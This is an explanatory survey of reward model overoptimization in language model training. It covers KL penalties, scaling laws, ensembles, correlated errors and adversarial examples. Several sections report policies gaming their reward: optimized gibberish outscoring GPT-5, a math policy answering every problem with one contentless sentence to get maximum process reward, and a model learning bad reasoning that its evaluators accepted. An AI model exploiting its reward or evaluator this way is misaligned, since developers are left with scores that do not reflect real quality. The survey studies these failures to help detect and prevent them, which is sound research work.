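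At a given distance from the starting policy, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalty stopped the policy from moving further, so its effect on the gold score was like that of ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who uses a KL penalty still has to know at what distance the gold score peaks.

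Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a longer answer may nearly always be better within the range of lengths in that data, but no better beyond it. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors, quality would keep rising with the proxy score.

The experiment leaves out some problems that real systems have, including errors in the human judgments that real reward models learn from. The policies were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not apply to policies that can.

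The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods, developers train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summarization, with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. As the policies moved further from the starting policy, their win rate first rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the policies were often at their best after a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well. One of the methods showed little or no overoptimization at the largest size.

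### How much optimization the data supports

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of $\min\{K,\log M\}$, where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence in nats and $M$ is the number of comparisons. This formula is based on the limit described under the first view.

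The limit comes from picking the largest of many random numbers. The largest of $N$ normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$ averages about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Moving the policy by $K$ nats raises the reward roughly as much as choosing the best of $e^K$ answers, which gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ different answers. If a fraction $p$ of them is relevant to the prompt, the largest reward we could hope to identify from them is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

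The amount of useful optimization therefore grows with the logarithm of the data. Supporting 5 nats requires $2pM$ to be about $e^5$, or 148, and supporting 10 nats requires it to be about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. Going from 5 to 10 nats takes about 150 times as many comparisons, such as 15 million instead of 100,000. It raises the maximum gain by only 41%, because the gain grows as the square root of the amount of optimization.

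This is the most favorable case, since it uses the upper limit on what any method could do. The paper also proves that one procedure comes close to that limit by comparing every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which takes about $M$ comparisons and yields a complete ranking, and then picking the best relevant answer. But this procedure covers only $\sqrt{2M}$ answers instead of $2M$, so going from 5 to 10 nats takes about 22,000 times the data. The true requirement in this model lies between the two figures.

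The researchers then tested the formula on real reward models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

The square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and about 95% to 96% when simulated noise made a third of the labels disagree with the gold model's ranking. A straight line in $M$ explained only about half. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well as its square root, explaining 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 99.2%. The two curves have nearly the same shape here because $\sqrt{\log M}$ only grows from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range of data. These fits are therefore strong evidence that the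 peaks grow very slowly with $M$, but weaker evidence for this exact formula.

The largest search in these experiments moved the policy by about 8 nats, so the calculation for 10 nats goes a little beyond what was tested. The researchers also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, rather than training one by reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further.

### Optimized gibberish

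Zhang and colleagues studied what a search can find when it isn't restricted to ordinary text. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the reward model's score, and converted the language model's output so that the search included strings that aren't natural language. The search used only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

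The results were obvious gibberish that mixed repeated word fragments, computer code and several languages. The table gives average scores over 100 prompts, for two ways of converting the output and for a second reward model. It also gives the share of texts that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Score, Llama-based reward model | Above GPT-5 | Score, Qwen-based reward model | Above GPT-5 |
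|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.5 | – | +8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Optimized gibberish, first conversion | +33.6 | 97.6% | +16.9 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, second conversion | +43.8 | 100% | +14.8 | 92.9% |

On the Llama-based model, the highest-scoring gibberish beats GPT-5's answers by an average of 26 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that a person would choose GPT-5's answer over the gibberish about four times in a trillion.

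Random gibberish scored far below real answers, and on the Llama-based model no sample beat GPT-5. This rules out the explanation that a reward model gives gibberish arbitrary scores, many of them high, because its training data contained almost none. A developer who tested the reward model on random strings would conclude that it handles gibberish well. High-scoring strings are rare even among gibberish, but the search finds them. Image classifiers similarly tolerate random noise but fail on optimized changes that are much smaller.

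The training record fits this explanation. With the second conversion, outputs scored −18 on average before any optimization, and only 1.1% beat GPT-5. The conversion stayed fixed throughout training, so the rise to +43.8 came entirely from the search. High scores could also depend on the whole string. With the first conversion, strings cut off after 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, while the full 2,048-token strings averaged over +30.

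Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, which limits what their result implies about ordinary training. Suppose the starting policy gave each token of the 2,048-token string a probability of one in a thousand, on average. A policy that always wrote this string would then have a KL divergence of about 14,000 nats from the starting policy. A gain of 26 points would outweigh the penalty only if the penalty were below about 0.002 points per nat. In a typical RLHF run with a stronger penalty, the total penalty would exceed the gain, so training would not favor this policy.

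The experiment is therefore poor evidence that chatbots trained on this reward model will start to write gibberish, but it is good evidence for the first view's prediction that the reward model doesn't give its highest scores to good answers. A KL penalty keeps a policy away from these strings but doesn't protect against errors closer to ordinary text.

### Reward models that check each step

Process reward models score each step in a chain of reasoning instead of judging the final answer. Developers use them mainly for mathematics, where one can check whether a high-scoring solution is correct. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models under increasingly strong optimization.

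The researchers first tested edits chosen without any search for high scores. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, changed the scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by less than 0.1 in most cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this test, the models had no strong bias toward any style. They were less reliable at detecting real faults. One, based on Qwen, often gave a solution the same high score after the researchers had attached it to an unrelated question. The other, from the developer Skywork, often failed to detect false assumptions added to the reasoning.

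Next, they used gradients to search for a short string of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems not used in the search. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model was more resistant, with a highest score of about 0.35. The search failed on the Qwen model, whose average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44 with 100 tokens.

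Finally, Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high school contest, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. They summarize the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

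The Qwen reward model failed because the policy had stopped doing mathematics and answered every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. This reward model checks for the first wrong step, and a solution's score is the score of its worst step. A sentence with no mathematical claim contains no wrong step, so it gets the maximum score.

That scoring rule probably also explains why the gradient search failed. The search could only add tokens to solutions that already contained errors, so the worst step still counted toward the score. Reinforcement learning could change the whole answer and even omit the steps. A reward model that withstands one kind of search may therefore fail immediately against another, even one that doesn't use its gradients.

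The policy trained against the Skywork model wrote elaborate but mistaken solutions. Rewording its solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, lowered their average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy averaged 0.25, so 43% of the gain in reward depended on style. The earlier test, which used ordinary solutions and a larger Skywork model, found that rewording had almost no effect. The two tests aren't exactly comparable, but together they suggest that a bias too weak to notice on typical text can account for much of the reward an optimizer gains.

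A language model of this size can solve hardly any of these contest problems, so it had little room for real improvement, and exploiting the reward model was the easiest way to get a higher reward. The results might look less bad with a more capable policy, which might have learned some mathematics too. Developers can also avoid this failure by adding a reward for correct final answers, which is possible in mathematics but not for most of what people ask of a chatbot.

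### Benchmark accuracy as a predictor

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a public set of comparisons with known answers. Accuracy would tell them everything they need if errors were independent of quality and both were normally distributed. A pairwise accuracy of $A$ would then mean that the real share of any gain in proxy score is

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(A-\tfrac12)\big).$$

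In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) calculated numerically how the share depends on accuracy and compared the result with real reward models. In their calculation, an accuracy of two thirds gives a share of 25%, 75% gives 50%, and 90% gives about 90%.

In one experiment, researchers trained ten reward models on the same kind of data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. Each model in turn served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For each pair, the researchers compared a policy optimized against the proxy with one optimized directly against the gold model, and measured the first policy's gain in gold reward as a fraction of the second's. The proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, had a rank correlation with this fraction of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A correlation of 1 would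 mean that accuracy and this fraction rank the proxies in the same order.

Accuracy was thus a useful guide, but proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Heavier optimization hardly lowered the gold score with one gold model, but lowered it for nearly every proxy with another. If errors were independent, we would expect the first pattern but not the second. All ten models came from the same base model and differed mainly in label noise, which probably makes accuracy look more informative than it would be for reward models from different developers.

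A reward model can be perfectly accurate, ranking every pair of answers correctly, and still be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. Training pushes the policy toward answers that score above average, in proportion to the difference. If the reward model gives all the likely answers nearly the same score, the policy barely changes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be arbitrarily slow in this case, and that a much less accurate reward model can raise the true reward faster.

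One experiment compressed the differences between a gold model's scores while keeping every ranking intact. A policy trained on the compressed scores improved significantly more slowly than policies trained on proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. Across the six reward models (five trained proxies and the compressed one), the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain, though the deliberately compressed model contributed to this figure.

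This result concerns the speed of learning and does not show that accuracy is unimportant under heavy optimization. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, the true reward with the proxies leveled off sooner than with the gold model, and sometimes fell. Proxies that were accurate on the benchmark data but not on the policy's own answers tended to do worst. For best-of-n, where only the ranking matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

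Results for public reward models are more mixed. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models with several reward models and had Chatbot Arena visitors vote on the results. This study is valuable because people, rather than another reward model, judged the outcome. Among the leading reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench correlated with lower human ratings after training. The study also found overoptimization under light selection on programming tasks where tests can check the answer. Many reward models were already choosing worse answers by best-of-32 sampling, a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats.

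*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, in which a reward model has to find the one correct answer among four. Scores on it correlate strongly with best-of-n results but predict reinforcement learning results less well, because those also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family of base models. If they don't, the trained policy can be much worse than the reward model's score suggests. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the correlation with policy quality was negative. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked has the highest score in Malik and colleagues' ranking, 84.1%.

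A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark tends to predict results best when optimization is light. Best-of-n picks among answers the policy already writes, which resemble those in a benchmark, while reinforcement learning produces new ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones best predicted the results of best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, the best predictor was accuracy at telling very good answers from middling ones, since those are the answers a trained policy is more likely to write.

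Tiwari and colleagues recommend that developers test a reward model more directly before using it, by optimizing against it and examining the results. This takes far more compute than running a benchmark, and a bad outcome may be due to the training method rather than the reward model. A good outcome applies only to the search method used in the test. The Qwen model would have passed a test that used gradient search, but a single reinforcement learning run showed that it rewards an answer with no mathematics in it.

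## Whether separately trained models share the same failures

Developers can use several reward models to check one another if the models make different mistakes, because an answer that one model overrates will usually get a low score from the rest. But if the models all learn the same fragile signal from the data, they will overrate the same answers, and their agreement will be little evidence that an answer is good. The view that models rely on real but non-robust signals predicts that separately trained models will share many failures, since it attributes those failures to the data. Independent errors would favor the view that robustness can be learned, since the majority votes described under that view work only when the rules err on different inputs.

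### Attacks that transfer and attacks that don't

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model it wasn't made for. This is common among image classifiers. Nakkiran altered each image to make a network trained on CIFAR-10 give a particular wrong label, then tested the images on a newly trained network of the same design. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, the new network gave the same wrong label 52.1% of the time. Under a looser Euclidean limit, it did so 82.5% of the time. Attacks also transfer between models from different developers. Nie and colleagues fooled ten commercial models with images optimized only on open ones.

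Transfer is hard to explain if adversarial examples are accidents of training. The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares such accidents to bugs in a hastily written program that passed its tests, and notes that this explanation doesn't fit well with different models giving the same wrong label to the same altered image.

Nakkiran showed that such accidents exist all the same. He trained ten more networks, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, and searched for images that would fool the original network $f$ but none of the others. At each step, the search lowered

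$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The first term pushes $f$ toward the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten on the correct one. With changes of up to 8 brightness steps, the images fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time. A new network, which had played no part in the search, gave the target label to only 0.8% of them.

A new network trained on these images also learns almost nothing about the target category. When Nakkiran used them in the fixed-target relabeling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the resulting network labeled only 2.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly. It gave 75.9% of them the wrong label that the training set had attached to pictures of the photograph's own category. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to features of the data. They also thought the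 result supported their account, because the images that didn't transfer were the same ones the network learned almost nothing from.

Errors that only one model makes can come from fitting mistaken labels. In another of Nakkiran's experiments, a network was trained to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can do this very robustly. The network was also robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had fitted almost all of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel value was enough to fool it on almost any test image. People's preferences are also noisy, so reward models might acquire errors in the same way.

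### How often an attack exploits one network's quirks

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often ordinary attacks exploit each kind of weakness. They trained four more networks with the same design and data as the attacked one but different random seeds, and averaged their outputs into a single list of probabilities, $\bar f$. For an image $x$ and its altered version $x'$, they computed

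$$\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\bar f(x),\,\bar f(x')\big)}{\text{average JS between real images of the two classes}}.$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical. A value near 1 means the change affected the other networks as much as replacing a real cat with a real dog would. A value near 0 means it hardly affected them, so the attack exploited a quirk of one network.

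The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1, for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10.

| Largest change per pixel value, of 255 | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: one-model quirks | Adversarially trained: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained: one-model quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
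| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Weak attacks often exploit quirks of a single network, while stronger ones mostly change features that all the networks use. Quirks can still be exploited at higher strengths, and Nakkiran found plenty of them with changes of 8 steps, but an ordinary search tends to move toward the shared features once it is allowed to go far enough. A second network is therefore a better check on weak attacks than on strong ones. But a score above 0.1 only means that the other networks' outputs moved noticeably, and they may still have given the correct label.

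Crawford and colleagues found further support for the distinction by randomly flipping, cropping, slightly rotating and recoloring attacked images. The networks had trained on photographs changed in the same ways, which encourages them to use patterns that survive such changes. Images from ordinary attacks kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Images attacked with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

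The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a model toward weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the share of quirks under the weakest attack from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to manipulate shared features stayed at 0.38 in Euclidean norm, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

Crawford and colleagues reexamined "robustified" data, the images that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt from an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave 42.2% robust accuracy against changes of 3 steps but only 2.0% against changes of 8 steps, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training at 8 steps. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8 steps scored below 0.1, so most of them exploited features that other networks trained on the same images had also learned. This is evidence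 against explaining the low accuracy by saying that the rebuilt images remove fragile features but do nothing about quirks.

Those networks had apparently learned fragile features again, even though their training images were meant to contain only robust ones. This fits Springer and colleagues' evidence that fragile features are often small parts of meaningful patterns. It also suggests developers can't remove shared failures just by filtering the training data.

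All the networks in each comparison had the same design and training method. Some of what Crawford and colleagues count as features of the data may therefore be effects of that design that wouldn't appear in a different kind of network.

### Taking the lowest score

How much it helps to combine reward models depends on whether they share errors. Suppose three reward models each overrate 1% of a language model's answers, scoring them above all the others, and score the rest correctly. The system draws n answers, gives each the lowest of its three scores, and keeps the answer with the highest result. One correct score is enough to reject a flawed answer, so it can be chosen only if all three models overrate it.

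If the models' errors are independent, all three err on the same answer with probability $0.01^3$, or one in a million. If a tenth of each model's errors are instead common to all three, they all err on 0.1% of answers. The table gives the chance that the system returns a flawed answer.

| n | One reward model | Lowest of three, independent errors | Lowest of three, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
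| 10 | 9.6% | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% | 63% |

If the models share a tenth of their errors, the ensemble allows ten times as many draws as a single model at the same failure rate, which is only about 2.3 nats more optimization. Adding models wouldn't help if they also scored the same 0.1% of answers wrongly, and if all the errors were shared, the ensemble would be no better than one model. Testing each reward model separately can't distinguish these cases, because each model's accuracy is the same in all of them.

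### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this rule in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of answers, and in some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five proxies on the same data, each with different random starting values in the output layer and a different order of examples. They then optimized a policy against the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for variance.

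In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy, or about 75% with noisy labels. The gold score never declined when the ensemble used the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty. With noisy labels, it did decline when the ensemble used simple averaging, which a single large overestimate can distort.

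Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

This setup favors ensembles. The gold model defines quality, so any bias the proxies learn from it counts as quality rather than as a shared error.

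Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human preferences for two of its three tasks. They pretrained language models of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with five runs at each size that differed only in random seed. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, giving 25 per task and size. On new comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

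Optimization revealed differences between the reward models that the test had not. When one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and those from different runs gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the reward model and its pretraining run. The other three quarters could be real quality or shared error, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

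Ensembles of five reward models helped, especially when each member came from a different pretraining run. The next table covers reinforcement learning on a dialogue task with the smallest reward models, using the average of the members' scores as the reward. A much larger reward model scored the results.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Five from one pretraining run | Five from different runs |
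|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakened, the single reward model failed first. The most varied ensemble withstood more optimization, but its score eventually fell too. The larger judge was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. Judging with a separate language model revealed more overoptimization.

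The lowest-score rule had no clear advantage over averaging here. In best-of-64 summarization with the largest reward models, the ensemble from different runs beat the starting policy 90.0% of the time with averaging and 88.3% with the lowest score, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also found that different ways of combining reward models performed similarly.

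Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for flaws that every member rewarded. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, or against any one of three of its five members, about 50% of answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. The members' scores tend to differ on borderline cases similar to their training data, but far from that data the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

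A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) covers averaging the scores of n reward models drawn independently from one training process. As n grows, the ideal policy for the average score approaches the ideal policy for the process's mean reward, and the gap in true quality between the two policies shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If that mean reward is biased, adding reward models only brings the policy closer to the ideal policy for the biased reward.

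Reward models do have many errors of their own. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. The two models differed only in the order of their training data. On all 128 test prompts, the policy found an answer that the first model rated above average and a gold model rated far below average. Disagreement between the two models had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score on such answers, but only −0.05 on ordinary answers. Disagreement can therefore reveal serious errors that only one of the models makes, and developers can train on the answers that cause it. But the search looked only for answers on which the models differ, so it doesn't measure how many errors they share.

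### Models from different families

Developers might get more independent errors by combining models from different companies. For two models with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied this formula to 15 open language models judging whether claims were true, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. If two models are each wrong 1% of the time, that correlation means they are both wrong 26 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Rare errors might be less correlated than the common ones in this study, but even a correlation of 0.1 would multiply joint failures by 11.

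Choosing models from different families helped little. When the researchers used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity, the correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

Better models may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

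Those studies involve no optimizer, but Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve school math problems. Its reward depended on the probability that evaluator models gave to "Yes" as the reply to "Is the answer correct?" With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed under longer training while the reward kept rising. Accuracy also collapsed when the reward was averaged across four evaluators, the model itself and three from other developers, because the model learned patterns of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. The evaluators were small, general-purpose models, so trained reward models might do better.

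Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimate how much a panel is worth. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with average correlation $\rho$, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. Four reward models from several families were worth about 1.5. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

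Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a panel's shared errors from its scores alone. If every judge scores an answer two points too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better and the judges were right. Finding the error requires outside information, such as a verified answer or a logical constraint.

Gorbett and colleagues use such a constraint by asking two models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. But if both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent.

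## Whether small-perturbation attacks are a good model of an optimizer

Most robustness research studies attackers that can change each pixel of an image by only a small amount. An optimizer working against a reward model can submit any answer it can produce, and it searches for high scores rather than for mistakes. Results on small changes could therefore overstate or greatly understate the danger from an optimizer.

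### Why researchers keep the changes small

To test a classifier on an altered image, researchers need to know the correct label. If the change is small enough, a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so they can reuse the original label and let a computer score any number of altered images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that it is difficult to evaluate a classifier automatically on images that aren't small alterations of labeled ones. Goodfellow and colleagues intended small changes as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped a solution would carry over to other problems.

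A fixed limit also makes it possible to prove that a model is robust. Certified defenses, as Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same everywhere within some distance of the input. One such method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to each, and answers with the label that the classifier gives most often. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets that label, with $p$ above one half, the answer can't change as long as the image moves by less than

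$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in the Euclidean norm. With noise of size 0.25 and a share of 99%, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. Ford and colleagues used the same expression as an upper limit on how far errors typically are from noisy images. Here it is a lower limit, because the smoothed classifier takes a vote over the noise.

Proofs are valuable because attacks often miss errors. Gilmer and colleagues report that by 2018, three papers had together shown that 18 proposed defenses were weaker than first claimed.

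### What real attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make an undetectable change to an input they hadn't chosen, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognizes the broadcast, but viewers don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a large border. A spammer writes the whole message from scratch and only needs it to deliver the advertisement. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

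Many papers on small-perturbation attacks mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. That attacker could also cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to handle missing signs even when there is no attacker.

The usual norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes most pixel values and so counts as a large change. Other changes of the same numerical size make the photograph look badly damaged.

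This criticism concerns security, and small changes can still be useful for studying how networks work. But it also applies to reward models, because a language model's answer doesn't have to resemble any original. Gilmer and colleagues themselves describe adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law.

### Inputs that people have to judge

Once attackers may submit any input, the correct label is no longer known in advance. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which human judges decide the label. Defenders publish a model that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains, and attackers, who can inspect its code and weights, may submit any image. An attack succeeds if the model confidently gives one label when all the judges agree that the image clearly shows the other object.

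A single successful attack defeats the model. To prevent a model from abstaining on everything, the rules require it to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first model to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

The contest is harder than a reward model's task in one way, because a single confident error counts as failure, whereas a reward model with a few errors may still be useful. It is easier in two other ways. A contestant may abstain on every strange image, while a standard reward model scores every answer. The contest also excludes ambiguous images, but an optimizer may well produce answers on which people disagree.

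Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a more formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. Let $x$ be an image that the model $f$ classifies correctly and $x'$ an altered version, where no norm limits the change to the pixels. Let $h(x)$ be the label that people most often give $x$, and $m(x)$ their average rating of how modified $x$ looks. The altered image must satisfy three conditions:

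$$h(x')=h(x),\qquad f(x')\neq h(x'),\qquad |m(x')-m(x)|\le\Delta.$$

The three conditions are that most people still see the same object, the model gives a different answer, and the altered image looks about as natural as the originals. All three depend on how people see the image, which automated measures of image quality predict poorly. Fazlija and colleagues therefore asked 346 people to rate real and altered images. They tested six published attacks, three that change colors and three that use image generators. With a tolerance $\Delta$ of 0.2, none of the attacks produced images that passed as unmodified. GPT-4o, used as an automatic judge, consistently flagged the altered images from only four of the six attacks.

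This definition is narrower than the contest's rules because it requires a starting image and a change that people don't notice, neither of which an optimizer needs. But images and answers pose the same practical difficulty, because someone has to judge each new one, and a learned judge may have errors of its own.

### A little test error is enough

An attacker with no limits can succeed without a sophisticated search. Gilmer and colleagues describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Against a model with 99% accuracy, this takes 100 tries on average. Training a model to resist small perturbations can make this attack easier by lowering its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

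The attacker still has to recognize an error, but it can do that with a more accurate model. Suppose a task has two possible labels, the target model is 99% accurate, and the attacker has a model that is 99.9% accurate with independent errors. On 10,000 inputs, the target makes about 100 errors and the attacker's model makes about 10. They disagree on about 110 inputs, and the target is wrong on about 100 of those. An attacker that picks inputs on which the models disagree will therefore fool the target about 10 times in 11.

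The attacker doesn't need the errors to be independent. If the target makes 100 errors and the better model makes 10 of the same ones, the two models disagree on only 90 inputs, but the target is wrong on all 90. Shared errors give the attacker fewer inputs to choose from, but make each one more likely to be an input the target gets wrong.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, disagrees with his co-authors about how much test error matters for security. He argues that attackers care less about how common errors are than about whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. His fast gradient sign method produces only one altered version of each photograph, a tiny share of all possible images. But most undefended models misclassify that version, so an attacker can rely on it.

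An optimizer searches for high scores, while both kinds of attacker search for errors, so an optimizer finds errors only when they raise the score. If a reward model sometimes underrates good answers, an attacker can find many errors, but an optimizer gains nothing by choosing those answers. A single overrated answer, however rare, can affect a strong optimizer's result more than all of those errors. Test error alone is therefore more informative about an unrestricted attacker than about an optimizer.

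### What limits each search

The searches also differ in what holds them back.

| Search | What it looks for | What limits it | Is the right judgment known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image attacker | A wrong label | The size of the change to each image | Yes, it is the original label |
| Best-of-n | The highest proxy score among n answers | No answer becomes more than n times as likely | No |
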